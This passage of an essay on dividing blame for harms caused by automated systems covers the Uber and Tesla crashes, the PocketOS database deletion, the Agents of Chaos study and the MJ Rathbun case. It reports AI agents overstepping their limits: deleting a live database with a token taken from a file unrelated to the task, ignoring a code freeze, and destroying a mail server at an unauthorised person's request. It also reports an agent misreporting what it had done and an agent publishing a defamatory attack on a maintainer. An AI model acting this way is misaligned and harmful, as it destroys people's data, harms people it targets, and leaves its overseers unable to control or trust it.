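Vasquez was therefore partly to blame, and Elish's term fits her poorly if it means someone with little control over what went wrong. It better describes how the blame was distributed. Uber relied on its driver to prevent a collision at the moment when its software held back the brakes. The company also knew that drivers broke the phone rule, because it had caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018 and fired nine. A distracted driver was foreseeable, and Uber could have guarded against one with a second person or an attention alarm, both of which it introduced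 after the crash.

Both Vasquez and people at Uber had enough control and knowledge to deserve some blame, so this isn't a responsibility gap. But the decisions at Uber were spread across managers and engineers, a problem of many hands, which made it easier to blame Vasquez, a single person recorded on video.

### How people divide blame

Awad, Levine and their co-authors tested whether the public tends to blame the human in such cases. In five studies, people in the United States read about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated separately, from 0 to 100, how much blame each driver deserved, so they could blame both heavily. In the first three studies, they also rated how far each driver had caused the death,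 and the researchers combined each driver's two ratings.

In some stories, only the backup driver made a mistake, by steering a car on a safe course into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the backup driver far more than the main driver, whether the backup was a human or a machine. The difference was about 60 points in the first two studies.

The results were different when both drivers made a mistake, as in Tempe. The main driver stayed on a course that would kill the pedestrian, and the backup failed to intervene. In the first study, with 786 participants, the human received about 17 points more blame than the machine. The second study found a similar gap and showed that having a human in the car reduced the machine's blame. A machine driving alone received a blame score of 75.6, compared with 59.5 for one that made the same mistake with a human backup.

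Awad and Levine warn that juries may therefore be too lenient with manufacturers, which would give them too little reason to make their cars safer. They suggest that federal safety rules may be needed instead. They also point to press coverage of a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for it.

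The later studies make this warning less persuasive. The gap was about 11 points when 375 people read realistic newspaper articles about the crashes, but fell to 2.6 points when the researchers repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000. A difference that small could be statistically reliable in a large sample but would be easy to miss in a jury room. Unlike jurors, the participants knew that the crashes were hypothetical, did not deliberate with one another, and did not hear lawyers or expert witnesses.

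### A jury divides the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to decide how to divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured (Insurance Journal, 2026).

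In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The driver bore the larger share. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million: $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages.

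McGee was a customer driving a car that Tesla had sold him, while Vasquez was an employee testing a car that nobody could buy. Autopilot was only an assistance system, so McGee was still supposed to be driving. The criminal court had to decide whether Vasquez was guilty, not how to divide the fault between her and Uber. The Florida jury could find that McGee had behaved very badly and still hold Tesla responsible for part of the harm.

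The jury put more of the responsibility on the human, which is in line with the blame experiments. But the verdict hardly supports the fear that juries will let manufacturers off. One verdict cannot show what juries usually do, and this one may be overturned.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals. In July, several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, argues that the verdict would expand product liability law by requiring carmakers to adopt non-standard features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would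 reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The appeal appears to be undecided as of early December 2026.

Another supporter, the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the foundation's lawyer points out that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is a weak reason on its own because, as with Tay, one party's blame does not reduce another's. Whether Tesla deserved punishment depends on what it knew and how it acted, not on whether it bore more than half the blame.

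### Cars without a driver

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take the blame. Police in California could ticket a human driver but had no equivalent way to penalise a driverless car, and *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* says the cars had "gotten away with it".

Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a car's manufacturer when they see the car apparently break a traffic law. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the procedure under a 2024 law, as part of the rules announced in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

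California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. At a traffic stop, the officer can leave the notice with the car's registration papers or hand it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

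The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026). The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars operate. These penalties suit software better than a traffic ticket, because one fault can affect every car in a fleet and a small fine might cost less than fixing it. But the system depends on the DMV using its powers, since the notice only starts an investigation.

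Driverless cars still rely on people, including remote staff who can assist or sometimes drive them. These workers could become the next moral crumple zone if companies blamed them for failures they had little chance to prevent. California's rules set training and licensing standards for remote staff, but officers issue notices of alleged traffic violations to the manufacturer. An officer may speak to a remote worker during a traffic stop, but only to say that the manufacturer will receive a notice.

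## PocketOS, 2026: one deletion and the many firms behind it

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. PocketOS had combined a model from Anthropic, a coding tool from Cursor and servers from Railway, whereas Uber had built its test car's driving system, chosen the settings and trained the driver itself. All four companies in the PocketOS case had been publicly named by the next day, but it was much less clear which of them should answer for the loss.

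### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the day after the deletion. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers can test changes without affecting customers. When it ran into a login detail that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a "volume", a block of storage on Railway's servers.

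To do that, the agent needed an API token, which works as a password for programs that send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but anyone holding it could also delete volumes.

The agent sent a single command to delete the volume, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database that customers depended on, along with its backups, which Railway stored in the same place. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and left him with a three-month-old backup.

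On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newest customers were missing from the restored database but were still being billed.

Railway recovered the data by Sunday. Crane then praised its chief executive, Jake Cooper, for restoring everything within 30 minutes of finding out, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. That figure makes Railway look faster than it did in Crane's earlier account, in which he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and Railway still could not tell him 30 hours later whether recovery was possible. The rental firms had a chaotic weekend, but the recovery spared them the permanent loss of three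 months of records.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent generated a list of the rules it had broken, which Crane published as a "confession" and treated as proof that Cursor's safeguards had failed.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted as it did. A language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation, which need not match what led to the command. One of the rules the agent quoted was also narrower than Crane suggests. It prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands", and git is a tool for managing versions of code. Any human programmer would have understood the point of the rule, but the written instruction PocketOS relied on did not mention deleting storage.

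Coding agents have produced such statements before and since. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to freeze all changes. It then called this "a catastrophic failure on my part", according to Fortune (2025). *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reported that another agent had deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes and apologised. These apologies do not commit anyone to repairing the damage or doing anything differently.

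### What each company supplied

**Anthropic** supplied Claude Opus 4.6, the model that generated the commands. It could have trained the model to stop and ask before doing anything irreversible, or to do so more reliably. ABC News asked Anthropic and Cursor for comment, but Leib's report includes no reply from either. Crane did not press Anthropic much and left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article.

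**Cursor** supplied the tool that gave the model its instructions and let it read files and run commands. Cursor could have blocked the deletion or required a person to approve it. Crane says Cursor's documentation describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production systems, and that its blog recommended human approval for sensitive operations. He also reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee admitted to a "critical bug" in a mode meant to restrict the agent, after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands anyway.

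It isn't clear why Cursor's guardrails did not stop this deletion. The command was an ordinary web request to Railway, so a filter that looks for familiar dangerous commands could easily have missed it. Only Cursor could settle this, and The State of AI reports that SpaceX has owned Cursor's parent company since August 2026.

**Railway**, which supplied the storage, the token and the backups, gave the most detailed reply. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay. It recovered the data because it also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. The deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, but they still existed.

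Crane says every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that customers could choose narrower ones, but concedes that the process did not make it obvious which to pick. The narrower tokens he describes for this kind of use can restrict a program to a particular area, such as one project, but do not restrict its actions there. A token for managing PocketOS's live web addresses might therefore still have been able to delete its live database, so Crane's argument seems stronger.

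Railway also had a recent warning. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API command and lost their production data. The customer, antjanlaban, does not mention an AI agent in *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. The employee did not mention disaster backups, though perhaps those could not have helped in that case. Crane's complaint drew more than 6.8 million views within days, and I suspect this helped him get an answer.

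**PocketOS** set the task, stored the token in a file and chose to rely on these three suppliers. It could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a recent copy of its data elsewhere. In his article, Crane calls the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design. He comes closest to discussing his own company's part when he writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

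Cooper told ABC News that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" that someone had given a token with full permissions. This account makes both the agent and the token the customer's responsibility. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, objects that calling an agent "rogue" does not explain how it got the power to cause harm. The PocketOS agent got that power from a token that Railway had designed and PocketOS had left in a file. Railway's blog post was franker than Cooper's statement, and Tom's Hardware read it as admitting some culpability.

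### Would the loss have happened without it?

One way to test whether something caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. The table applies it to six things that one or more of the companies could have done differently.

| Suppose that... | Who could have arranged it | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The model had stopped and asked about the login problem | Anthropic or Cursor | No deletion |
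| A person had to approve the command | Cursor or PocketOS | No deletion, if the person read it carefully |
| The token could change only web addresses | Railway | No deletion |
| The token was not in a file the agent could read | PocketOS | No deletion |
| API deletions took effect after 48 hours | Railway | Deletion, but PocketOS could have undone it at once |
| PocketOS had a recent copy of its data elsewhere | PocketOS | Deletion, but only a short disruption |

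Any one of these changes would probably have spared the rental firms most of the trouble they had that weekend. The loss happened only because all six safeguards were missing or failed together, so every company in the chain could have prevented it, and each can truthfully say the same of the others.

Adding safeguards makes the system safer but makes this problem worse. If a system has ten safeguards run by ten companies and a harm gets past all of them, ten companies pass the test instead of four. Things that nobody would blame also pass the test, such as the mismatched login detail that started the incident.

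The results also depend on the alternative used for comparison. Without any AI model, the deletion would not have happened that afternoon, but PocketOS would presumably have used a different model if Anthropic's had not existed. The fairer comparison is with a model that is better at stopping to ask, but there is no public test of how other models would have handled the same task with the same files.

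Railway's role also depends on which loss is meant. Its API design helped turn a mistaken command into an outage, but its disaster backups prevented permanent data loss.

Causation therefore only narrows the field to four companies. Distinguishing between them requires asking what each knew and how easily it could have acted, as in the earlier example of the shop's refund policy. Railway does badly on both counts. It knew that API deletions were immediate, it had already built the delay for its website, and a customer had lost data this way less than two weeks before. After Crane's post, it extended the delay to the API within days. Railway (2026) announced that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" could no longer wipe out data in one step, something scripts had been able to do long before AI agents arrived.

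Less is known about Anthropic and Cursor. The agent's exact behaviour may have surprised both companies, but after the Replit incident neither could reasonably be surprised that a coding agent might delete a live database.

### Was it PocketOS's own fault?

Many people thought Crane was blaming everyone but himself. The blogger genxjamerican (2026), in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, agrees that Cursor, Claude and Railway share the blame but says Crane does too. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production code. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Crane as a deployer of the system. On this view, an operator taking ordinary care would not have lost the data, and the suppliers' failings are irrelevant.

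Some of the criticism is slightly inaccurate. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes PocketOS as running the agent on live systems when it should have kept it in a test environment. By Crane's account, the agent was working in a test environment and used the token to get out. PocketOS's mistake was to leave a token for the live system where the agent could find it.

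Criticism of keeping the key in a file is only partly right. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user told sungkhum that other customers should be fine as long as they did not keep such a key "in a random file like this guy did". But Crane believed that this key could only change web addresses. Many careful programmers would leave a low-risk key in a file, and Railway admits that its token page did not make the risk obvious.

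It is much stronger on backups. A company whose customers cannot operate without its data should keep a recent copy with a different provider, whether or not it uses AI. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April needed one just as much. Railway stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane calls this "buried", but checking where the backups are is a basic part of running a database. With a copy from the previous night, PocketOS would have lost less than a day of bookings.

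Crane's own evidence also counts against him. He lists several earlier incidents in which Cursor's agents ignored instructions and destroyed files, to show that Cursor should have known better. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected," but the incidents were public, so a customer that relied on written rules to restrain the same agent should arguably have known better as well.

The objection is right that ordinary care by PocketOS would probably have prevented any serious loss, but that doesn't excuse the suppliers, because ordinary care by Railway would have prevented it too. PocketOS was not a moral crumple zone. Crane's company decided what the agent could reach and where to keep its data, whereas Rafaela Vasquez could not change how Uber's car braked. Crane also told his side of the story to millions of people.

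The objection also barely applies to the car rental firms, which had not chosen the agent, the token or the storage and probably did not know that any of these existed. They spent Saturday working out who had booked which car, and none of the blame belongs to them, however the four companies divide it.

### How contracts move the loss

Contracts often determine who pays before anyone asks who was at fault. Software suppliers usually disclaim responsibility and cap their liability, commonly at what the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a company that paid $200 a month for a coding tool could recover at most $2,400, even if the tool's mistake cost it $100,000. Terms for AI products often add that customers are responsible for the actions they let an agent take.

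Each contract also binds only the parties to it. A rental firm that wanted compensation would normally turn to PocketOS, because it had no agreement with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic. PocketOS would then have to recover the money from suppliers whose terms are likely to protect them. The loss therefore tends to stay with small companies near the end of the chain, which write the fewest contracts and have the least power to change the product. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but did not say whom he might pursue. Product liability law can override some of these contract terms.

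Banks have recently gone further by making customers answer for agents that the bank did not supply. In October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts because "you don't want rogue agents" (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Bank of America limited agents' access while it worked out who should be liable for payments agents authorise (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

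About five weeks later, JPMorgan, Citibank, Bank of America and two other banks had changed their terms so that customers who authorise an agent on their account bear the cost of its errors, according to Qué!'s *JPMorgan, Citibank y Bank of America avisan* (2026). Citibank's terms treat everything the agent does as the customer's own act, and the Korean news site Wikitree (2026) reports that this applies even if someone hacks the agent.

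The banks have a reasonable argument that they did not choose the agent and cannot test every one a customer might use, whereas Air Canada had put its chatbot on its own website. But the customer usually cannot test the agent either. The agent's developer is best able to make it safer, but is not a party to the agreement between the bank and the customer. Terms like Citibank's also give the bank less reason to build the kind of protection that Railway lacked, such as a delay before an unusual payment leaves the account. California is examining whether the banks are shifting these losses unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

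### An agent that obeyed the wrong person

Nobody asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study by Natalie Shapira, Chris Wendler and colleagues, describes a case in which someone asked an agent for a deletion without having the authority to request it. The researchers set up six agents in a live test environment and gave them their own email accounts, long-term memory, access to a shared chat server and the ability to run commands on a computer. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some cooperatively and some trying to make them fail.

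One agent destroyed its owner's mail server at the request of someone else, over a single confidential message. The agent reported that it had dealt with the matter, but the outside company that hosted the mailbox still had the message, so the person who made the request did not get what they wanted.

Shapira and colleagues ask who is responsible for this but leave the question open. Their candidates are the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted the agent's access, the developers of the software that let it run any command, and the company that trained the model. The four human or corporate candidates all pass the but-for test, as do the companies behind the PocketOS deletion. The researchers were deliberately looking for failures, so the study cannot show how often agents behave like this in ordinary use.

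The person who made the request is an additional party, one the PocketOS case did not have. Someone who tricks an agent into wrecking a stranger's email deserves much of the blame, as did the users who fed slurs to Tay, but someone who makes an innocent request and gets a disproportionate result may deserve none. Under terms like Citibank's, the owner of an agent that emptied a bank account on a stranger's orders would bear the loss in either case. The researchers knew who had made the request because they had recruited the participants. Outside a laboratory, the person giving an agent its orders may be anonymous, and is sometimes the agent's own operator.

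## MJ Rathbun, 2026: an agent whose operator stayed anonymous

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. The agent had a public account and a blog, but its operator, the person most likely to deserve blame, was anonymous. By contrast, the companies in the PocketOS case were all publicly named within a day.

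### The rejected code and the attack

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that AI coding tools had led to a surge of poor contributions, so the maintainers required a human who understood the changes to take responsibility for any new code.

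On 10 February the agent submitted a change that tests suggested would speed up part of the library by roughly 36%, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*. Shambaugh closed the request. The project had set the task aside for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than making the change himself would have taken, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up depended too much on the machine and was not worth having.

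The agent replied on GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, with a link to its blog. In a 1,100-word post there, it accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity, and trying to protect "his little fiefdom". The agent had searched his past contributions and looked up personal information about him, and it presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable".

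The agent soon published an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its blog rather than his account. He thinks he was unusually well prepared, because he already knew how such agents worked and had time to publish a reply the next day.

The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh regards this as accountability working properly, because readers knew whom to complain to and the site had a reputation to lose. He had no one to complain to about the agent, whose operator stayed anonymous.

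Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. They said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize," they wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

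### How the set-up hid the operator

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools that let it act on a computer and online. According to *Agents Unleashed*, OpenClaw can run on a person's own computer or on a virtual machine in the cloud. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, kept separate from everything else on the hardware that runs it. Users don't have to register.

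The operator said they had run the agent on a virtual machine and given it its own accounts so that it could not leak their personal data. Most of this is good practice. PocketOS would have had less trouble if its agent had been confined to a machine with no useful passwords on it. But the same separation hid the operator's name from the public. A reader of Shambaugh's blog traced the agent's profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943, but this did not identify the operator.

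The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no one company saw everything the agent was doing. The Decoder presents this as the purpose of switching, while Shambaugh's wording could also describe a side effect. People also change models to save money or get better answers. Whatever the reason, switching made abuse harder to notice, because a provider that handled only the search through Shambaugh's old contributions, for example, would have seen what looked like ordinary research.

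GitHub could see the agent's public activity but not the operator's private messages to it. Only the operator could see both, along with the agent's settings and the requests it sent to each model.

### What the activity records can show

Shambaugh asked for help analysing the agent's behaviour, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, sent him a spreadsheet showing how to do it. With a fuller set of GitHub data, Shambaugh found that the agent had been active for 59 hours, day and night, from Tuesday evening until Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that period.

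The long run of activity is good evidence that software produced most of it, because hardly anyone could post at regular intervals for two and a half days, but it doesn't rule out human intervention. Telling an agent to write a harsh reply takes a few seconds and leaves no trace on GitHub. The operator had also told the agent to schedule reminders for itself, which would produce regular activity whether or not someone was also sending it instructions.

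Eight hours after Tuesday evening, in the early hours of Wednesday, an operator in the same time zone would probably have been asleep. But the operator's location is not public, and people who run AI agents as a hobby sometimes stay up late. Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which can reveal where a person lives. He thinks the plot mainly reflected when American users were awake, because the agent was often responding to other people.

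The agent published two posts of about 1,000 words each in quick succession, both based on research into Shambaugh. Shambaugh thinks this was too fast for a person working by hand. If so, a model wrote the text, but a person could still have ordered or approved it.

The writing styles also differed. The agent's posts were full of dashes, bold type, headings and other common signs of AI writing. The operator's statement had spelling mistakes and rambled more. It also used curly apostrophes where the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggests someone typed it in a word processor and pasted it in. These differences make it likely that a person wrote the statement and a model wrote the attack, but they don't show what the person had told the model to do.

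The agent said in a GitHub comment that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. This matches what the operator said, but in the same comment the agent named its own account as the party that had deployed it. Like the PocketOS agent's "confession", the comment is weak evidence, and Shambaugh gives it little weight.

### Three explanations

In his last post on the affair, Shambaugh sets out three explanations and puts odds on them:

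- The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator ordering, reading or approving it (75%). Either the operator had given it a combative personality or it had drifted into one by editing its own settings. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two.
- The operator told the agent to write the attack, or saw it happening and approved it (20%).
- There was no autonomous agent, and a person wrote the attack or got a chatbot to write it (5%).

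These numbers are Shambaugh's judgement, not a calculation. To his credit, he thinks the explanation kindest to the operator is the most likely, even though he was the victim. He still puts the chance that the operator's main claim is false at one in four.

The activity records show a 59-hour run, which would be very surprising if a person had done everything by hand, so they count heavily against the third explanation. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. A run that long is about as likely with one hostile instruction from the operator as with none, so the odds between the first two explanations stay roughly where they were, at nearly four to one.

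Most of the evidence that helps decide between the first two concerns motive. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else. Shambaugh thinks a troll would not have arranged this, although a troll who had already gone viral might well have stopped there. On the other side, the operator waited six days, stayed anonymous and may have wanted attention. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, but Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. One of his readers argued that the attack was too unlike the agent's other posts to have been unprompted. In a blog post, the programmer Willison (2026) writes that an OpenClaw agent might do this unprompted, but that it is also trivial to prompt one to do it.

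The third explanation gets as much as 5% because people were pretending to be agents at the time. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans were behind 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. iAfrica reports that Moltbook left login credentials exposed for a while, so anyone could impersonate an agent there. But the attack on Shambaugh appeared on GitHub and the agent's own blog, so Moltbook's problems are only indirect evidence about it.

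Shambaugh had hoped to settle the matter by seeing the history of the agent's personality file. He had asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to prove it by posting a unique key from one of its accounts. The operator showed that they controlled the agent's blog by publishing their statement there, but neither form of proof could show that the statement was true.

To check the statement, an outsider would need the operator's messages to the agent, the earlier versions of the file and the requests sent to the models. The operator released only a copy of the file. The agent published a nearly matching copy, without the last few lines. That copy does not independently confirm the operator's, because the operator could have controlled what the agent published. Neither copy proves what the file contained when the agent wrote the attack.

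The operator's statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" in the middle of a series of denials. The operator almost certainly left out a "not", so it would be unfair to treat this as a confession. Still, Shambaugh had little besides this statement to show what the operator had told the agent to do.

### The defence of not having looked

Suppose the operator was telling the truth and neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a user in this position can use the system's autonomy as a defence. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), a blog post from a Berlin internet research institute, distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for creating or running a system that can produce harmful statements. The operator's defence addresses only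 responsibility for the particular statement.

Whether the operator was responsible in the second way depends largely on whether they were negligent. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed negligence as a formula, B < P × L. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by how bad the harm would be (L). Nobody can put real numbers on these for MJ Rathbun, but the formula separates the points in dispute.

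The operator's best argument is that P, the probability of harm, looked small. Shambaugh knew of no earlier case of an agent doing this outside a test. Most of the personality file told the agent to be brief, direct and funny, and its "only real rule" began with "Don't be an asshole". The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. Theahura, a blogger Shambaugh quotes, called it "a very tame configuration". Shambaugh also believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked through their websites, so an operator might have expected the models to refuse here too.

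The operator could also say they did not write the whole file. OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own personality, and the operator did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame and Defraud* anticipates this kind of difficulty, arguing that nobody will be able to fully predict agents once they have adapted to their surroundings, and that society may sometimes want to hold the agents themselves responsible.

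That last suggestion would have been no use to Shambaugh, because the agent had no money or reputation of its own to lose. The excuse about the file is also weak, because the file included an instruction for the agent to notify its user of any changes. Either the agent did not do so, in which case the operator could have checked the file, or it did and the operator ignored the notification.

The case for negligence begins with the low burden of taking precautions (B). The agent told its operator about comments on its submissions, and the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also told it to blog often so that they could read the blog "rather then getting messages", so reading the blog was their chosen method of supervision. Reading the attack before it went out would have taken about five minutes, and the operator could have required approval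 only for posts that named a person.

P was also higher than the operator's defence suggests. The agent's job was to offer code to strangers, who were bound to reject some of it. Its personality file included instructions not to let people "bully or intimidate" it and to "push back when necessary", and it had a public blog where it could do so. The operator only had to foresee the kind of harm, not this particular post. Ten years after Tay, they had good reason to expect that a program publishing freely under such instructions might insult somebody.

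It is unclear how often agents attack people like this. In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents (Matias, 2026). A reasonable operator might have thought an attack very unlikely on any one day, but this agent ran day and night and dealt with many projects, so the small chances added up.

The operator was probably negligent before the attack, though a sympathetic judge could disagree. Their conduct in the six days afterwards is much harder to defend. After posting the link to its blog, the agent told the operator that its matplotlib submission had received negative feedback. The operator says they replied only "you should act more professional". They could have read the post, taken it down and stopped the agent within minutes. They have never explained why they didn't, and Shambaugh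 guesses that they were too interested in how the experiment would turn out.

The two periods also differ under the theories of ignorance described earlier. Zimmerman's strict view might excuse the operator for the attack, if they sincerely saw nothing wrong in letting an agent publish posts they hadn't read. It offers much less of an excuse for the period after the agent told them that people were objecting. The agent attacked nobody else in those six days, so the extra harm may have been small, but the post stayed up and other maintainers kept dealing with an unsupervised agent.

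MJ Rathbun's operator was responsible for both configuring the agent and watching it. In the Uber case, the company configured the test car and Vasquez was supposed to watch it, so people could argue about which of them failed. The companies that supplied MJ Rathbun's models might share some blame if their models should have refused to write the attack, but nobody knows which model wrote it.

Another approach would hold the operator responsible without proof of carelessness. Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in a passage Willison quotes, argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Shambaugh would then not have to argue about what the operator read, but he would still need to find out who the operator was.

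### Ways to find an operator

Shambaugh wrote that finding out whose computer an agent runs on is "impossible" in practice. That is true for someone with only public information, but several companies probably held records that pointed to the operator, and courts can order companies to hand them over. Shambaugh does not seem to have tried this. He invited the operator to stay anonymous, and when he found clues to their location and demographic, he kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. The case does not show whether the following routes would have worked.

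| Route | What the victim needs | What it could reveal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code host, such as GitHub | The agent's account name and, normally, a court order | An email address and the internet addresses that used the account | The operator used a throwaway email address and a service that hides their internet address |
| Model provider | The provider's identity, a court order and logs that still exist | Billing details, and perhaps the operator's instructions | The operator used several providers or bought access through a reseller, or the provider has deleted the logs |
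| Server host | The internet address of the virtual machine, probably from the code host | The customer's name and payment details | The virtual machine ran on the operator's own computer, or the host is abroad and ignores the order |
| Payment records | The name of a company the operator paid, then an order to the bank or card issuer | A legal name and address | The operator used free services, cryptocurrency or a prepaid card |

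GitHub is the obvious place to start because it is the only company the victim can name. Its terms allow automated accounts, but a person must set each one up, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does. The address need not contain anyone's real name, so the victim may need a second court order for the email company's records.

The model providers' logs would be the most useful evidence, since they might show whether the operator had ordered the attack, but they are also the hardest to use. Shambaugh did not know which models the agent had run on, and providers often delete business customers' requests within about a month. Even if every provider cooperated, someone would have to piece the logs together, and the agent's requests to the models would not necessarily include everything the operator had told it.

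In the United States, a victim usually seeks such records by suing an unknown defendant under the name "John Doe" and asking the court for permission to send companies subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence. Each company's answer may identify the next company to ask. Once the victim learns the defendant's name, they replace "John Doe" with it and the lawsuit continues.

Courts review these requests carefully because the US Constitution protects anonymous speech. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court set out a test that many others have followed in some form. The person suing must try to notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact statements at issue and produce enough evidence to support each part of the claim. The court then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's right to remain anonymous. Without such a test, a company could sue a critic just to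 learn their name and then drop the case.

Shambaugh might have had trouble passing that test. Defamation generally requires a false statement of fact, and calling someone insecure or accusing them of guarding a fiefdom is closer to opinion. He would have had to rely on the invented details and show that they damaged his reputation. He would also have needed to show fault, which Mark Walters failed to do in his case against OpenAI. At this stage, though, a court would be unlikely to demand much proof of facts that only the operator could know.

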